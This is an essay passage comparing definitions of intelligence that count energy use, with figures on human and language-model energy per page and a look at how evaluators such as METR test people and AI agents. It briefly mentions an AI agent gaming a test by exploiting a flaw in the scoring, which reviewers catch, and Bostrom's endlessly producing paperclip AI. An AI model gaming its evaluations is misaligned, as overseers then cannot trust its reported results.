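The expected energy use is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the last plan it is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 3.4 kJ. The best a child can do without looking is take the covered route, which uses 5 kJ, so looking saves 1.6 kJ even after counting the energy it takes. The saving would be 4.6 kJ compared with the direct route, but 3 kJ of that comes from switching to the covered route, which the child could do without looking.

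Looking saves energy only if the chance that the neighbour appears is between about 3% and 83%. Below that range the child should just go, and above it the child should take the covered route straight away. In this example the look supplies 0.88 bits of information in Shannon's sense, but that number doesn't determine how much energy is saved. If the covered route took 12 kJ instead of 5, the same 0.88 bits would save 2.5 kJ after subtracting the energy used to look.

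Even for this small problem, the child needs the three things Lawrence considers necessary for prediction: a model of how the neighbour behaves, data about where the neighbour is now, and enough computation to work out the consequences before the ball rolls into the pond. Lawrence takes the list from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could foresee everything because it knew every force and the position of every object. Laplace argued that people must rely on probabilities because nobody has such knowledge. Lawrence adds "measured skepticism", a readiness to doubt one's model and data without rejecting them.

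The example also shows an ambiguity in the 2017 rule, which compares agents with the same goal and the same information. A child who looks over the fence soon has more information than one who doesn't, so the rule seems not to cover the case it should explain. The sensible reading is that both children must start with the same information. Getting more information is then one of the actions being compared, and the energy it takes counts.

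### Luck, quality and purpose

Suppose one child runs straight over without looking, and the neighbour happens to be out. This child spends 2 kJ, while a careful child who looks first spends 2.5 kJ. Taken literally, the 2017 rule makes the careless child more intelligent on seven days out of ten. Lawrence acknowledges that it can be very hard to pick the most intelligent action before events unfold. It is also hard to judge afterwards which action was most intelligent, because the energy spent depends on both judgement and luck.

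Repeating the task reduces the role of luck. Over ten balls, the careless child does better only if the neighbour never appears, which has a probability of about 3% if the appearances are independent. For a single action, the better measure is expected energy use, which depends on the probabilities rather than on what happened to follow.

The definition must then specify whose probabilities count. A child who believes that the neighbour appears only 2% of the time will correctly conclude from that belief that looking isn't worth it, and will lose heavily in the long run. If the belief came from bad information, the same-information condition rules out comparing this child with a better-informed one. But if the child misread good information, a measure of intelligence should detect the mistake. To tell which happened, a tester needs to know what each child had seen, which the tester can control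 in a laboratory but rarely in everyday life.

Results also differ in quality. Suppose one weather program uses 1 kilowatt-hour and gets 80 days out of 100 right, while another uses 100 kilowatt-hours and gets 90 right. If the task is to be right on at least 75 days, both succeed and the first is more intelligent by Lawrence's definition, but if the task requires at least 85, only the second succeeds. The definition therefore gives a clear ranking only after someone has set the threshold for success, and exceeding that threshold doesn't make a program more intelligent.

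Saving energy is irrelevant to some tasks. A runner who wants to burn 2,000 kJ can't do so with less energy, although a clever one might save time. A good poem may take as much energy to write as a bad one, so the measure misses what readers care about. If the first proof of a theorem had no earlier method to improve on, the only available comparison may be a blind search through all possible proofs, and even a clumsy proof saves an enormous amount of energy compared with that. This problem matters for superintelligence because the most impressive tasks would be those that nobody has managed before.

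Lawrence uses the definition against Bostrom's example of an AI that must make a million paperclips and keeps making more because it can never be certain that it counted correctly. Lawrence replies that using energy needlessly under uncertainty contradicts his definition, and that an intelligent agent would suspend judgement and do nothing until it knew more. He is right if the task is to make a million paperclips and the machine has already done so. But if the task is to make success as certain as possible, each extra paperclip helps slightly, and the machine has no reason to stop. The definition does not remove Bostrom's worry, which is about tasks specified in the second way.

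### Can a steam valve be intelligent?

Lawrence's favourite example of an overlooked intelligent system is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton fitted to steam engines. Its weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, gradually closing the steam valve. Before the governor, a human operator had to watch the engine and adjust the valve. The governor responds to information about speed and saves steam while keeping the engine at a steady speed, so it seems to meet every part of the definition, though few people today would call it artificial intelligence.

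Lawrence criticizes the public's tendency to treat intelligence as whatever people can do and computers can't, which means a task no longer counts as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A century ago "computers" were people, often women, who calculated mathematical tables, but hardly anyone now considers a phone intelligent for doing the same work.

That is a fair description of the habit, but most people in Watt's day would also have thought the governor unintelligent. It responds to one quantity in one way. A critic could exclude it by requiring a decision to involve comparing alternatives, but would then need a test for whether a machine compares anything. It is simpler to accept that the governor is somewhat intelligent at regulating steam engines and has no ability elsewhere. This is not absurd if intelligence is measured only on a given task. In Carnap's terms, Lawrence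 gives up some similarity to the ordinary word in exchange for exactness.

Lawrence's own contrast between engineering and evolution is a harder case for this definition. Engineers try to achieve a purpose with as few resources as possible, so a water pump has a single route for the water. Living things have a lot of spare capacity, because an organism must survive surprises before it can be efficient. Lawrence says the first rule for a natural system is "don't be stupid". Species that become too efficient in one narrow setting are especially likely to die out.

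An energy measure can get this backwards. In a year without breakdowns, a waterworks with no spare pump uses less energy than one that keeps a spare running, so it seems more intelligent even though it has no backup if its only pump fails. A tester could in principle include rare failures in the expected energy use, as with the neighbour. But Lawrence stresses that designers can't list everything that might go wrong in an uncontrolled environment, and the calculation would leave out any failure nobody had thought of. The measure is therefore most reliable for tasks with known conditions, such as those in a factory, and least reliable in unpredictable conditions, where people most value good judgement.

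### Do resources belong in the definition at all?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reject counting resources in a definition of intelligence. Their own definition measures success in many environments but not the resources used to achieve it. They quote several researchers who mention resources, among them Wang and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and reply that such additions are "either superfluous, or wrong".

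They call the addition superfluous if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, since every agent then works under limits anyway, and wrong if the limits are avoidable. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, and say nobody would consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is much smaller.

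A rat's brain is several hundred times lighter than ours, so a measure that divided ability by brain size would rank the rat far above Einstein. Lawrence's rule also ranks the rat higher on any task that both complete, even if they make identical decisions, because moving its smaller body takes less energy. A tester could reduce this problem by counting only the energy that each agent's choices add or save, but would then need a baseline again.

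The argument from superfluity is weaker. All agents have limits, but not the same ones. If a program that fills a data centre outperforms one that runs on a phone, the fact that both have limits does not show how much of the difference comes from better methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the opposite view. He begins with what he calls optimisation power, the ability to bring about outcomes that the agent prefers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, lists all possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and calculates

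optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

Opening a lock that has a million combinations, only one of which works, therefore takes about 20 bits of optimisation power. Each extra bit means a target half the size. A thief who tries every combination and a thief who finds the right one by listening to the clicks get the same number of bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) pointed out that exhaustive search is usually the best method if the resources used don't count. Yudkowsky agrees that they must count, and defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

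Yudkowsky's example is natural selection. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed billions of years and countless failed organisms. It would look extremely intelligent if we didn't divide its achievements by the resources it used. Yudkowsky thinks it is stupid by human standards, because engineers with the same time and as many experiments would do far better.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later led MIRI, supposes in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011) that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He can now achieve many more goals in many more environments, yet he is no more intelligent than before. Dividing what he achieves by the resources he uses explains why. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adds the case of two agents that achieve equally much, one of them using far more resources. It seems natural to say that the agent using fewer resources acts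 more intelligently.

Both add a requirement of breadth, which gives Yudkowsky's full phrase, "efficient cross-domain optimization". A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. The MIRI writers want a single measure across many domains, so they need some way of combining them. Lawrence, by contrast, needs only a task, so his definition gives the bee full credit for its hives.

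In Legg and Hutter's formal theory, a rich agent and a poor one with the same policy have the same intelligence, because an agent is nothing more than its policy and money belongs to the environment. This weakens the objection about the gift of money. Extra computing power can change the policy itself, however, so the disagreement is about the resources an agent thinks with. Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as an important aim for AI research, but they treat this "efficiency of intelligence" as separate from intelligence. Their measure also favours fast learners, because slow learners collect less reward along the way. In that respect it overlaps with Chollet's idea of learning efficiency.

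### The trouble with dividing

The economist Robin Hanson called it naive to simply divide performance by the resources used, and Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) largely concedes the point. Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. The reason is that, with blind guessing, each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts. Going from 40 to 80 bits would therefore take about a trillion times as many attempts, but the second mind used only twice as many calculations as the first.

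Bits are also an imperfect measure of achievement. One reader of the same post imagines having to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two answers work, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because far more answers are acceptable. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy only because a human reader spots the pattern at once, and that it is the harder task for blind search. His reply keeps the measure consistent, but it also confirms that the number of bits doesn't measure how difficult a task is for any actual person or machine. Legg raised a similar objection under the earlier post, that a tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if each step indicates where to go next.

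Another reader suggests that a resource must be useful for several goals, and that using it for one must leave less for the others. By this definition, what counts as a resource depends on what the agent wants. An hour with friends takes time from someone who is trying to finish a report, but for someone who isn't, that hour is the goal itself. This explains why saving energy is a poor standard for the runner.

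Yudkowsky eventually calls dividing by total resources "handwaving" and says he may have to settle for a partial order, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is close to Lawrence's approach, which compares the energy used to reach the same goal. Both approaches avoid having to decide how to weigh results against resources, but they must leave some pairs unranked.

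An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Two machines attempt 100 engineering problems, first with a small energy budget and then with a large one. These are the numbers they solve:

| Energy budget | Large machine | Small machine |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kJ | 20 | 60 |
| 9,000 kJ | 90 | 65 |

Suppose that in normal use the large machine spends 9,000 kJ and the small one 600 kJ. If only results count, the large machine is more intelligent, because it solves 90 problems and the small one solves 60. If the tester divides by energy, the small machine is more intelligent, because it solves one problem per 10 kJ and the large one solves one per 100 kJ. The partial order doesn't rank them, because the small machine does better on the small budget and the large machine does better on the large one. The full table is more useful than any of these three results. It is a simple example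 of what economists call a production function, which shows how output changes with input. Hanson proposed this approach instead of division.

For people affected by what a machine does, the right measure is its results, without dividing them by the resources it used. Yudkowsky himself considers the notion of a powerful optimisation process, with no such division, sufficient for deciding whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. For example, a machine that can break into a bank is a threat to the bank even if it uses a great deal of electricity to do so.

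Measuring efficiency helps researchers tell whether a new program is better designed or has merely had more hardware, and helps a company decide whether the program is worth running. Efficiency is also a better guide to what might happen if many more people could afford the machine. But it can mislead as a measure of ability. Djordjevic, who keeps capability and efficiency separate, points out that a fully trained system may be learning nothing new, so it would score zero for efficient learning even though it could still adapt to a wide range of situations.

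Even when efficiency is measured per joule, the comparison still depends on the given task. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures, one for how much an agent learns about its environment per joule and one for how much control it has per joule. They stress that the results hold only relative to a benchmark, a fixed set of test conditions.

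Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't account for energy use either. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would satisfy it even if it consumed the output of a power station. Lawrence could still rank a person above that machine on every task they completed equally well, because the person used less energy. The definitions don't contradict each other, since Bostrom's concerns what a machine can achieve and Lawrence's concerns the energy it uses. Some forecasts need to consider both. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply" than people, which excludes a highly capable machine whose electricity bill makes it more expensive than human labor.

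## Can human and machine energy use be measured on the same terms?

A joule is the same amount of energy in a muscle as in a computer chip, so Lawrence's definition gives people and machines a common unit. Comparing them also requires deciding which energy to count toward a task, and either can appear to use less depending on that decision. For a person writing a letter, the count could include only the brain's energy, or also the energy used to sustain the body, heat the room and feed the writer through years of learning to write well. For a language model, it could include only the energy used by the chips that run it, or also the energy used to cool them and to train the model.

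### From the brain to the power station

Suppose the task is to write an acceptable 500-word page. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, so the page takes an hour and 40 minutes. The brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. Writing the page uses 33 watt-hours (Wh) if only the brain is counted, and 167 Wh if the whole body is.

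Ren and colleagues used a wider boundary and counted the writer's share of the electricity that an average American uses at home, which comes to 850 Wh for the page. They also calculated a figure of about 16,800 Wh based on total US primary energy use per person, which includes fuel for cars, factories and power stations.

One estimate for Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized model that Meta released in 2024, puts the energy used by the main chips running it at 10 Wh a page. The rest of the server brings this to 17 Wh, and cooling and power distribution add another 17%, for a total of 19.5 Wh. Engineers express this last step as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) gives the usual formula, energy = power × running time × PUE, but warns that it hides how much the result depends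 on what is counted.

At 19.5 Wh, the model uses less energy than the brain alone. But a brain uses almost as much power at rest as at work. If writing adds 1 watt, the page requires only 1.7 Wh of extra energy, less than a tenth of the model's total. Takahashi and Hayashi want researchers to report extra energy separately from the baseline, because an efficiency figure is ambiguous without the split. The extra energy is relevant to deciding whether to write one more page, while the total is relevant to deciding whether to keep a writer or a server at all.

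### Twenty years of meals

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed counting much more of the energy that goes into a human. Asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived and who learned to escape predators and do science. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the exchange, and *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) describes criticism of the comparison by industry leaders and sustainability advocates.

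A human body running at 100 watts uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an estimate of 7,200 MWh for training GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, or about 410 times as much. But the 100-watt figure covers only the energy the body burns, and raising an American child also takes energy for heated classrooms, school buses and hospitals. At the average American rate of primary energy use, a person accounts for about 1,760 MWh in 20 years, so training GPT-4 took roughly four times as much. Training the earlier GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 MWh, less than one person's 20-year total.

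This last comparison is unfair to the child, because the child's figure is for primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose, while GPT-3's covers only the electricity they produce. If a power station turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, training GPT-3 took about 3,200 MWh of fuel, and the child again used less energy.

The ranking also depends on how many tasks the energy of upbringing or training is spread over. A person's upbringing supports only one working life. Suppose a writer spends 72,000 working hours producing about 43,000 pages. Each page then carries some 400 Wh of upbringing on top of the body's 167 Wh. A trained model can write for millions of people. If it took 7,200 MWh to train and uses 19.5 Wh a page, its total energy per page falls below the writer's after about 13 million pages, the output of 300 such careers. At ten times the energy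 per page, this would take about 19 million pages. Training therefore adds very little energy per page when a model is widely used, but a lot when few people use it.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) calculates how long a model takes to use as much energy answering requests as it used in training. For a model that took 7,200 MWh to train and uses 0.34 Wh per answer, this is almost six years at 10 million requests a day and three weeks at a billion. Nobody outside the companies can make this calculation for the newest models, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the leading developers have not published the training energy of several of them.

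Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* reports that Altman called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He preferred to compare a trained model's answer with a person's, and thought AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure. It is reasonable to count training for both humans and models, or for neither. His point about evolution doesn't favor the machine, though, because models learn from text that people wrote. If the energy our ancestors used counts toward a person's total, it counts toward the model's as well.

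The 0.34 Wh is Altman's own figure, from June 2025, for an average request to ChatGPT. That much energy would run a brain for about a minute or a whole body for 12 seconds. By this figure, ChatGPT uses less energy than the whole body on any question that takes a person longer than 12 seconds, but more on quicker questions. Energy use also varies widely between requests. Popular Science's *Certain AI prompts generate 50x more CO₂ than others* describes research in which models that reason step by step before answering used far more energy. An answer that took 50 times the average would use 17 Wh, enough to run a brain for 51 minutes.

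Published figures don't cover every stage for a single model, so the table combines the running energy of Llama-3-70B with the estimate for GPT-4's training. It also includes Gemma-2B-it, a small model that can run on a phone. People and machines alternate:

| Writer and what counts | Energy per 500-word page |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it, with cooling | 0.24 Wh |
| Person, extra brain energy at an assumed 1 watt | 1.7 Wh |
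| Llama-3-70B, main chips only | 10 Wh |
| Llama-3-70B, server and cooling | 19.5 Wh |
| Person, whole brain | 33 Wh |
| Llama-3-70B, plus training shared by 300 million pages | 44 Wh |
| Person, whole body | 167 Wh |
| Person, body and upbringing | 570 Wh |
| American, home electricity | 850 Wh |
| Llama-3-70B, plus training shared by 1 million pages | 7,200 Wh |
| American, all primary energy | 16,800 Wh |

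Running Gemma takes less energy than a person uses under any of the boundaries in the table. The remaining doubt is whether a model that small writes an acceptable page.

### People and AI on the same work

The best-known comparisons date from 2024 and concern models that developers have since replaced. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions from producing a 250-word page. For the human writer, they divided an American's yearly emissions by the hours in a year and counted 50 minutes' worth, which gave 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide. The same method gave 180 grams for an Indian writer. The figure for ChatGPT was 2.2 grams. Most of that was a share of the emissions from training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that those emissions were divided among 300 million requests.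 Across two models and two countries, AI emitted between 130 and 1,500 times less than the person.

The study had no measured working time for illustrations, so it divided their average price, $200, by an illustrator's hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours. Its estimate for the image generator Midjourney came from an interview in which the company's chief executive guessed how many operations an image takes. The resulting advantage for AI was between 310 and 2,900 to one. Errors of a factor of two or three in such guesses wouldn't reverse the result, but a different choice of what to count on each side could.

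Ren's study, which shares three authors with Tomlinson's, covered energy, water and cost as well as carbon. It left out the training of both humans and models. The American writer used 44 times as much energy as Llama-3-70B when only home electricity was counted, and about 860 times as much when all primary energy was. An Indian writer used only 3.4 times as much as the model. Ren and colleagues recognize that it looks odd to count someone's fridge toward the energy used to write a page of text. They argue that an employer rents part of a person's life but pays a wage that supports all of it, so the environmental account should include what the wage supports.

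This is a defensible way to estimate the environmental impact of labour, but wages also pay for evenings and weekends. Applying the argument consistently would mean dividing the whole year's impact by about 1,800 working hours, which gives an hourly figure almost five times higher. A more serious objection is that the writer doesn't stop eating or turn off the fridge when a model writes the page. Society would save the energy implied by the large ratios only if the person were no longer there to use it. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the time they gain in ways that also harm the environment.

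Counting household energy does not work when measuring intelligence. By Ren's figures, the American uses 13 times as much energy as the Indian to write the same number of words in the same time. On Lawrence's definition, the Indian would be the much more intelligent writer because of differences in home electricity use. Ren and colleagues did not intend their figures as a measure of intelligence, but ranking minds by energy use requires excluding the household, and probably also the parts of the body that have nothing to do with writing.

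Both studies also assume that the model's page is good enough. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that a person who takes a minute to type the request and a few seconds to wait for the answer causes 30 grams of emissions in that time, about 15 times as much as the AI. When that time is counted, an American writing the page alone causes about 44 times the emissions of one using ChatGPT, down from more than 600 times. If the model's draft then needs 20 minutes more checking than the person's own would have, the ratio falls to little more than two to one.

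A later study of programming reached the opposite result. Jahangirova, Mousavi and Zie (2025) compared manual coding with coding assisted by a language model on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and found that the carbon footprint was about 33 times larger with the model. Codeforces runs every program against automatic tests, so a plausible but faulty program fails, and the energy used on failed attempts counts toward the total for a successful one. Nobody tested the pages in the writing studies. Because the tasks differ in this way, the two results don't contradict each other, and neither applies to "intellectual work" in general.

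### An imitation game with an energy meter

*Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) adds energy use to Turing's test. Two players sit in one room and an interrogator in another. One player must answer truthfully, and the other lies to pass for the truthful one. With each answer, the interrogator learns how much energy the player used to produce it. Winchell then asks what will happen when a machine plays the liar. The test includes energy because text alone cannot distinguish a person from a machine that sends exactly the same words, or show that a person has copied out a machine's answer.

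Winchell calls the meter a "psychoergometer". It would have to measure the energy behind an answer in the same unit for brains and computers. He says that no such device exists and that one is impossible in practice, but he treats the reasons as obvious. Another of his remarks suggests a problem that better instruments wouldn't solve. He argues that the energy behind an answer includes the energy used to keep the knowledge it relies on. For example, a system that has to report the result of a coin toss a year later uses less energy if it stores the result in two bits rather than four. By that standard, the meter would have to run for as long as a player had remembered anything relevant. It would also need a rule for dividing the energy used to keep each memory among all the answers that draw on it.

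As a fallback, he suggests a simpler device that measures only part of the energy. But the choice of part can decide the outcome. In one of Winchell's examples, a person takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. In that time the brain uses 0.17 Wh and the body 0.83 Wh, while an average ChatGPT answer takes 0.34 Wh. The person is therefore more efficient than the machine if only the brain's energy is counted, but less efficient if the whole body's is. A pocket calculator would use less energy than either, which is why Winchell says nobody should use a language model for sums.

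Another weakness of the game is that its meter can detect only machines that need more energy than people do. A machine that needs less can waste energy until its reading looks human. Winchell expects machines to match human efficiency on most tasks eventually, and considers the game essential until then. He also accepts that the game's ranking of the players would apply only to the questions asked.

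### Landauer's limit

Physics might offer a basis for comparison that doesn't depend on a choice of practical boundary. Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can give off (2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin), applies to neurons as well as silicon. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. This lowers the cell's entropy, roughly the number of ways it could be arranged. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat.

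But people and machines both use far more energy than the limit requires. A 500-word page contains about 24,000 bits in ordinary computer text. Erasing them at the limit would give off 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, while Llama-3-70B uses about 70,000 joules to write the page and a brain about 120,000. Writing involves many more erasures than the finished text contains bits, and nobody knows the minimum. Both writers could therefore become far more efficient before the limit mattered, and it is no help in judging which of them is more intelligent today.

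Even applying Landauer's limit requires deciding which energy use to count. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a machine that receives blank memory from outside. It can copy what it learns into the blank cells by reversible steps, which can in principle give off as little heat as one likes if they happen slowly enough. The machine then seems to learn using almost no energy, because the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted. Landauer's limit applies again only if the account includes preparing the memory or if the machine has to reuse its own.

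### Four measures from 2025 and 2026

Several researchers have tried to put intelligence and energy into one formula. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power by its intelligence:

watts per intelligence = P / (w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + wₙ·sₙ).

Each s is a score between 0 and 1 on one task, each w is that task's weight, and a lower result is better. Perrier starts from Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable environments, but nobody can compute it, so he uses a finite list of tasks instead. The weights, which determined the earlier comparison between the person and the program in arithmetic, appear again in the denominator.

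Perrier also uses Landauer's limit to derive a minimum for watts per intelligence. The proof assumes that a system's intelligence is at most a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations it performs. He reasons that planning means comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, which overwrites memory. That is plausible for many systems, but the proof applies only where the assumption holds, and Perrier concedes that it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

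Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, inverted the ratio and measured it. They tested more than 20 language models, all small enough for a laptop or workstation, on eight types of chip. The tasks were about a million requests, half of them real messages to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning questions. Their "intelligence per watt" is the share of correct answers divided by average power. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, through better models (3.1-fold) and better chips (1.7-fold). Measured per joule instead of per watt, it rose 18-fold over the same period, because newer chips also finish sooner.

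The study counts only the energy of the chip that runs the model, not the rest of the computer or any cooling, and software readings of power can be off by 10 to 15%, according to the study. This is good enough for comparing one laptop model with another, but not for comparing either with a person. For ordinary chat, an answer counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's reply, so a person would be held to a standard set by machines. The ratio of accuracy to power also gives high scores to systems that are usually wrong but draw very little power. One of the tests offers ten choices per question, so a chip that guesses at random gets 10% right. If it draws a thousandth of a watt, it scores 100 per watt, while a model that gets 90% right on 100 watts scores 0.009.

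Takahashi and Hayashi's measures of learning and control per joule count bits rather than correct answers. If a robot doesn't know which of eight equally likely mazes it is in, finding out gives it three bits of information. If this takes six joules, it has learned half a bit per joule. The measure of control uses empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations. A robot that can reliably bring about any of 16 distinguishable situations has four bits of empowerment, whether or not any of those situations is desirable.

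Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example shows why they call such numbers relative to a benchmark. It compares two language models of different sizes trained on the same text. The larger one predicts new text better, saving about 0.45 bits per word or word fragment, or 450 million bits over a test of a billion fragments. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy. But the length of the test is a convention, like the choice of mazes, and with ten billion fragments the same two models would have scored 1 bit per joule.

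### A universal scale?

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, promises more, a measure "on a universal scale" that covers passive matter, thermostats, language models and people. An intelligent system, on this view, makes things happen that would hardly ever happen by themselves. Take a set of outcomes that are valid, meaning acceptable by the standards of the field, and that would occur with a small probability δ if the system did nothing. If the system raises the probability to *p*, its intelligence is

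(*p* − δ) / δ.

A controller that raises the probability of an outcome from one in a thousand to one in two scores 499, while a stone scores 0. Despite the name of the measure, the formula doesn't include the energy used. Chattopadhyay accounts for that separately, and gives his highest scores before subtracting the energy used for measurement, memory and erasure.

Chattopadhyay compares people with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on the task of producing an excellent English sentence. He uses an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ meaningful sentences and assumes that ten million are excellent, based on 2,000 great books with 5,000 sentences each. A meaningful sentence picked at random therefore has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of being excellent. He sets an expert human's chance of success at about 1, which gives a score of 5 × 10¹⁴. GPT-5 scores 6.25 × 10¹³, an eighth of that.

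The human score is not based on measured performance, since it assumes an expert who succeeds, one "conditioned on producing exemplary" sentences. Nobody judged GPT-5's sentences either. The factor of eight comes from a statistic about how unpredictable each letter is, 0.77 bits in a collection of older books and 0.74 in GPT-5's prose. Over an assumed 100 letters, the difference of 0.03 bits adds up to three bits, and 2³ is 8. With 200 letters, the machine would be 64 times worse. If its prose had been less predictable than the books, the same calculation would have given it an impossible chance of success above 100%, and random typing would have scored higher still. Chattopadhyay describes the result as a rough central estimate and includes a correction term, which he sets to zero. It is better not to use the result to compare people and machines.

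The definition is more interesting than this application, but it isn't universal in the sense needed here, because someone has to choose what would happen without the system, which outcomes are valid and how finely to distinguish them. Chattopadhyay acknowledges this and regards these choices as conditions of measurement rather than defects. They also determine which system scores highest. In his table, Maxwell's demon, sorting the molecules in a cubic millimetre of air, gets a score with hundreds of trillions of digits, far above any human writer's, though it can't write a sentence. The same formula produces both scores, but the tasks differ, and the formula doesn't establish how much gas sorting is equivalent to a given amount of writing.

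The other physical theories introduce the task at a different point. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* tries to calculate where an agent ends and its surroundings begin by looking for the smallest boundary that makes the agent most efficient. That would remove the need to choose a boundary arbitrarily, but someone must still specify the goal.

Djordjevic states that the goal is "not something derived from physics alone", and illustrates this with three imaginary agents that see two bits at a time. One bit determines which action succeeds, and the other is meaningless. The first agent learns to use the relevant bit, the second memorises every combination, and the third memorises only the meaningless bit. At Landauer's limit, the first and third agents give off exactly the same heat, so a tester could not tell them apart by heat alone, even though the first always acts correctly and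 the third does no better than chance.

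## What do comparisons on given tasks show?

When a tester can't distinguish two agents by heat, the tester can set both a task and see which succeeds. Three such tests are now prominent in comparisons of people and machines. One measures the difficulty of software tasks in hours of skilled human work, another uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and a third counts the moves a newcomer needs to work out an unfamiliar game.

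### Giving people and machines the same test

In a fair comparison, differences in scores come from differences in ability, not from test conditions such as access to tools. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with an AI assistant that would do anything they asked. These pupils solved more practice problems than classmates without an assistant, but scored 17% lower than them once it was taken away. The practice results alone would therefore have put the two groups in the wrong order.

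METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents it compares them with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. "Human" here means a specialist rather than a typical adult. However, these specialists are new to the project, so they work more like a freelancer or a new employee than the colleague who wrote the code. METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

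METR also asks people to finish as quickly as possible. People told to be quick may hand in rougher work than people told to be right, and people paid by the hour have a reason to take longer. Models have a limit on how much text they may produce, and METR checks whether a model failed only because that limit was too low.

Human participants are expensive. If two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, that takes 3,200 hours of skilled work for a very small sample. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a four-hour task. If two more people gave up after a full day, the result would be the same, although the task is clearly harder than four hours suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the estimated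 length of task that AI models can handle by 28 to 47%.

A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, did badly at a set of simple-looking puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one of these games. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed its history when that grew too long. The score tripled, and the same model completed all six levels of that game.

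People fail for irrelevant reasons too. Someone who fails a written driving test in a language they barely read may still know the rules of the road well. Before inferring that an agent lacks an ability, a tester has to rule out misunderstood instructions, missing tools, too little time and, for people, boredom. Success is usually better evidence, but an agent can succeed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's reviewers look for such runs and change their scores.

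### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which it expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR first estimates how long people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the agent on each task six times. Finally it fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

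where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time, *h* the horizon, and *k* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

This measure counts the time a human needs for a task, not the time the machine needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

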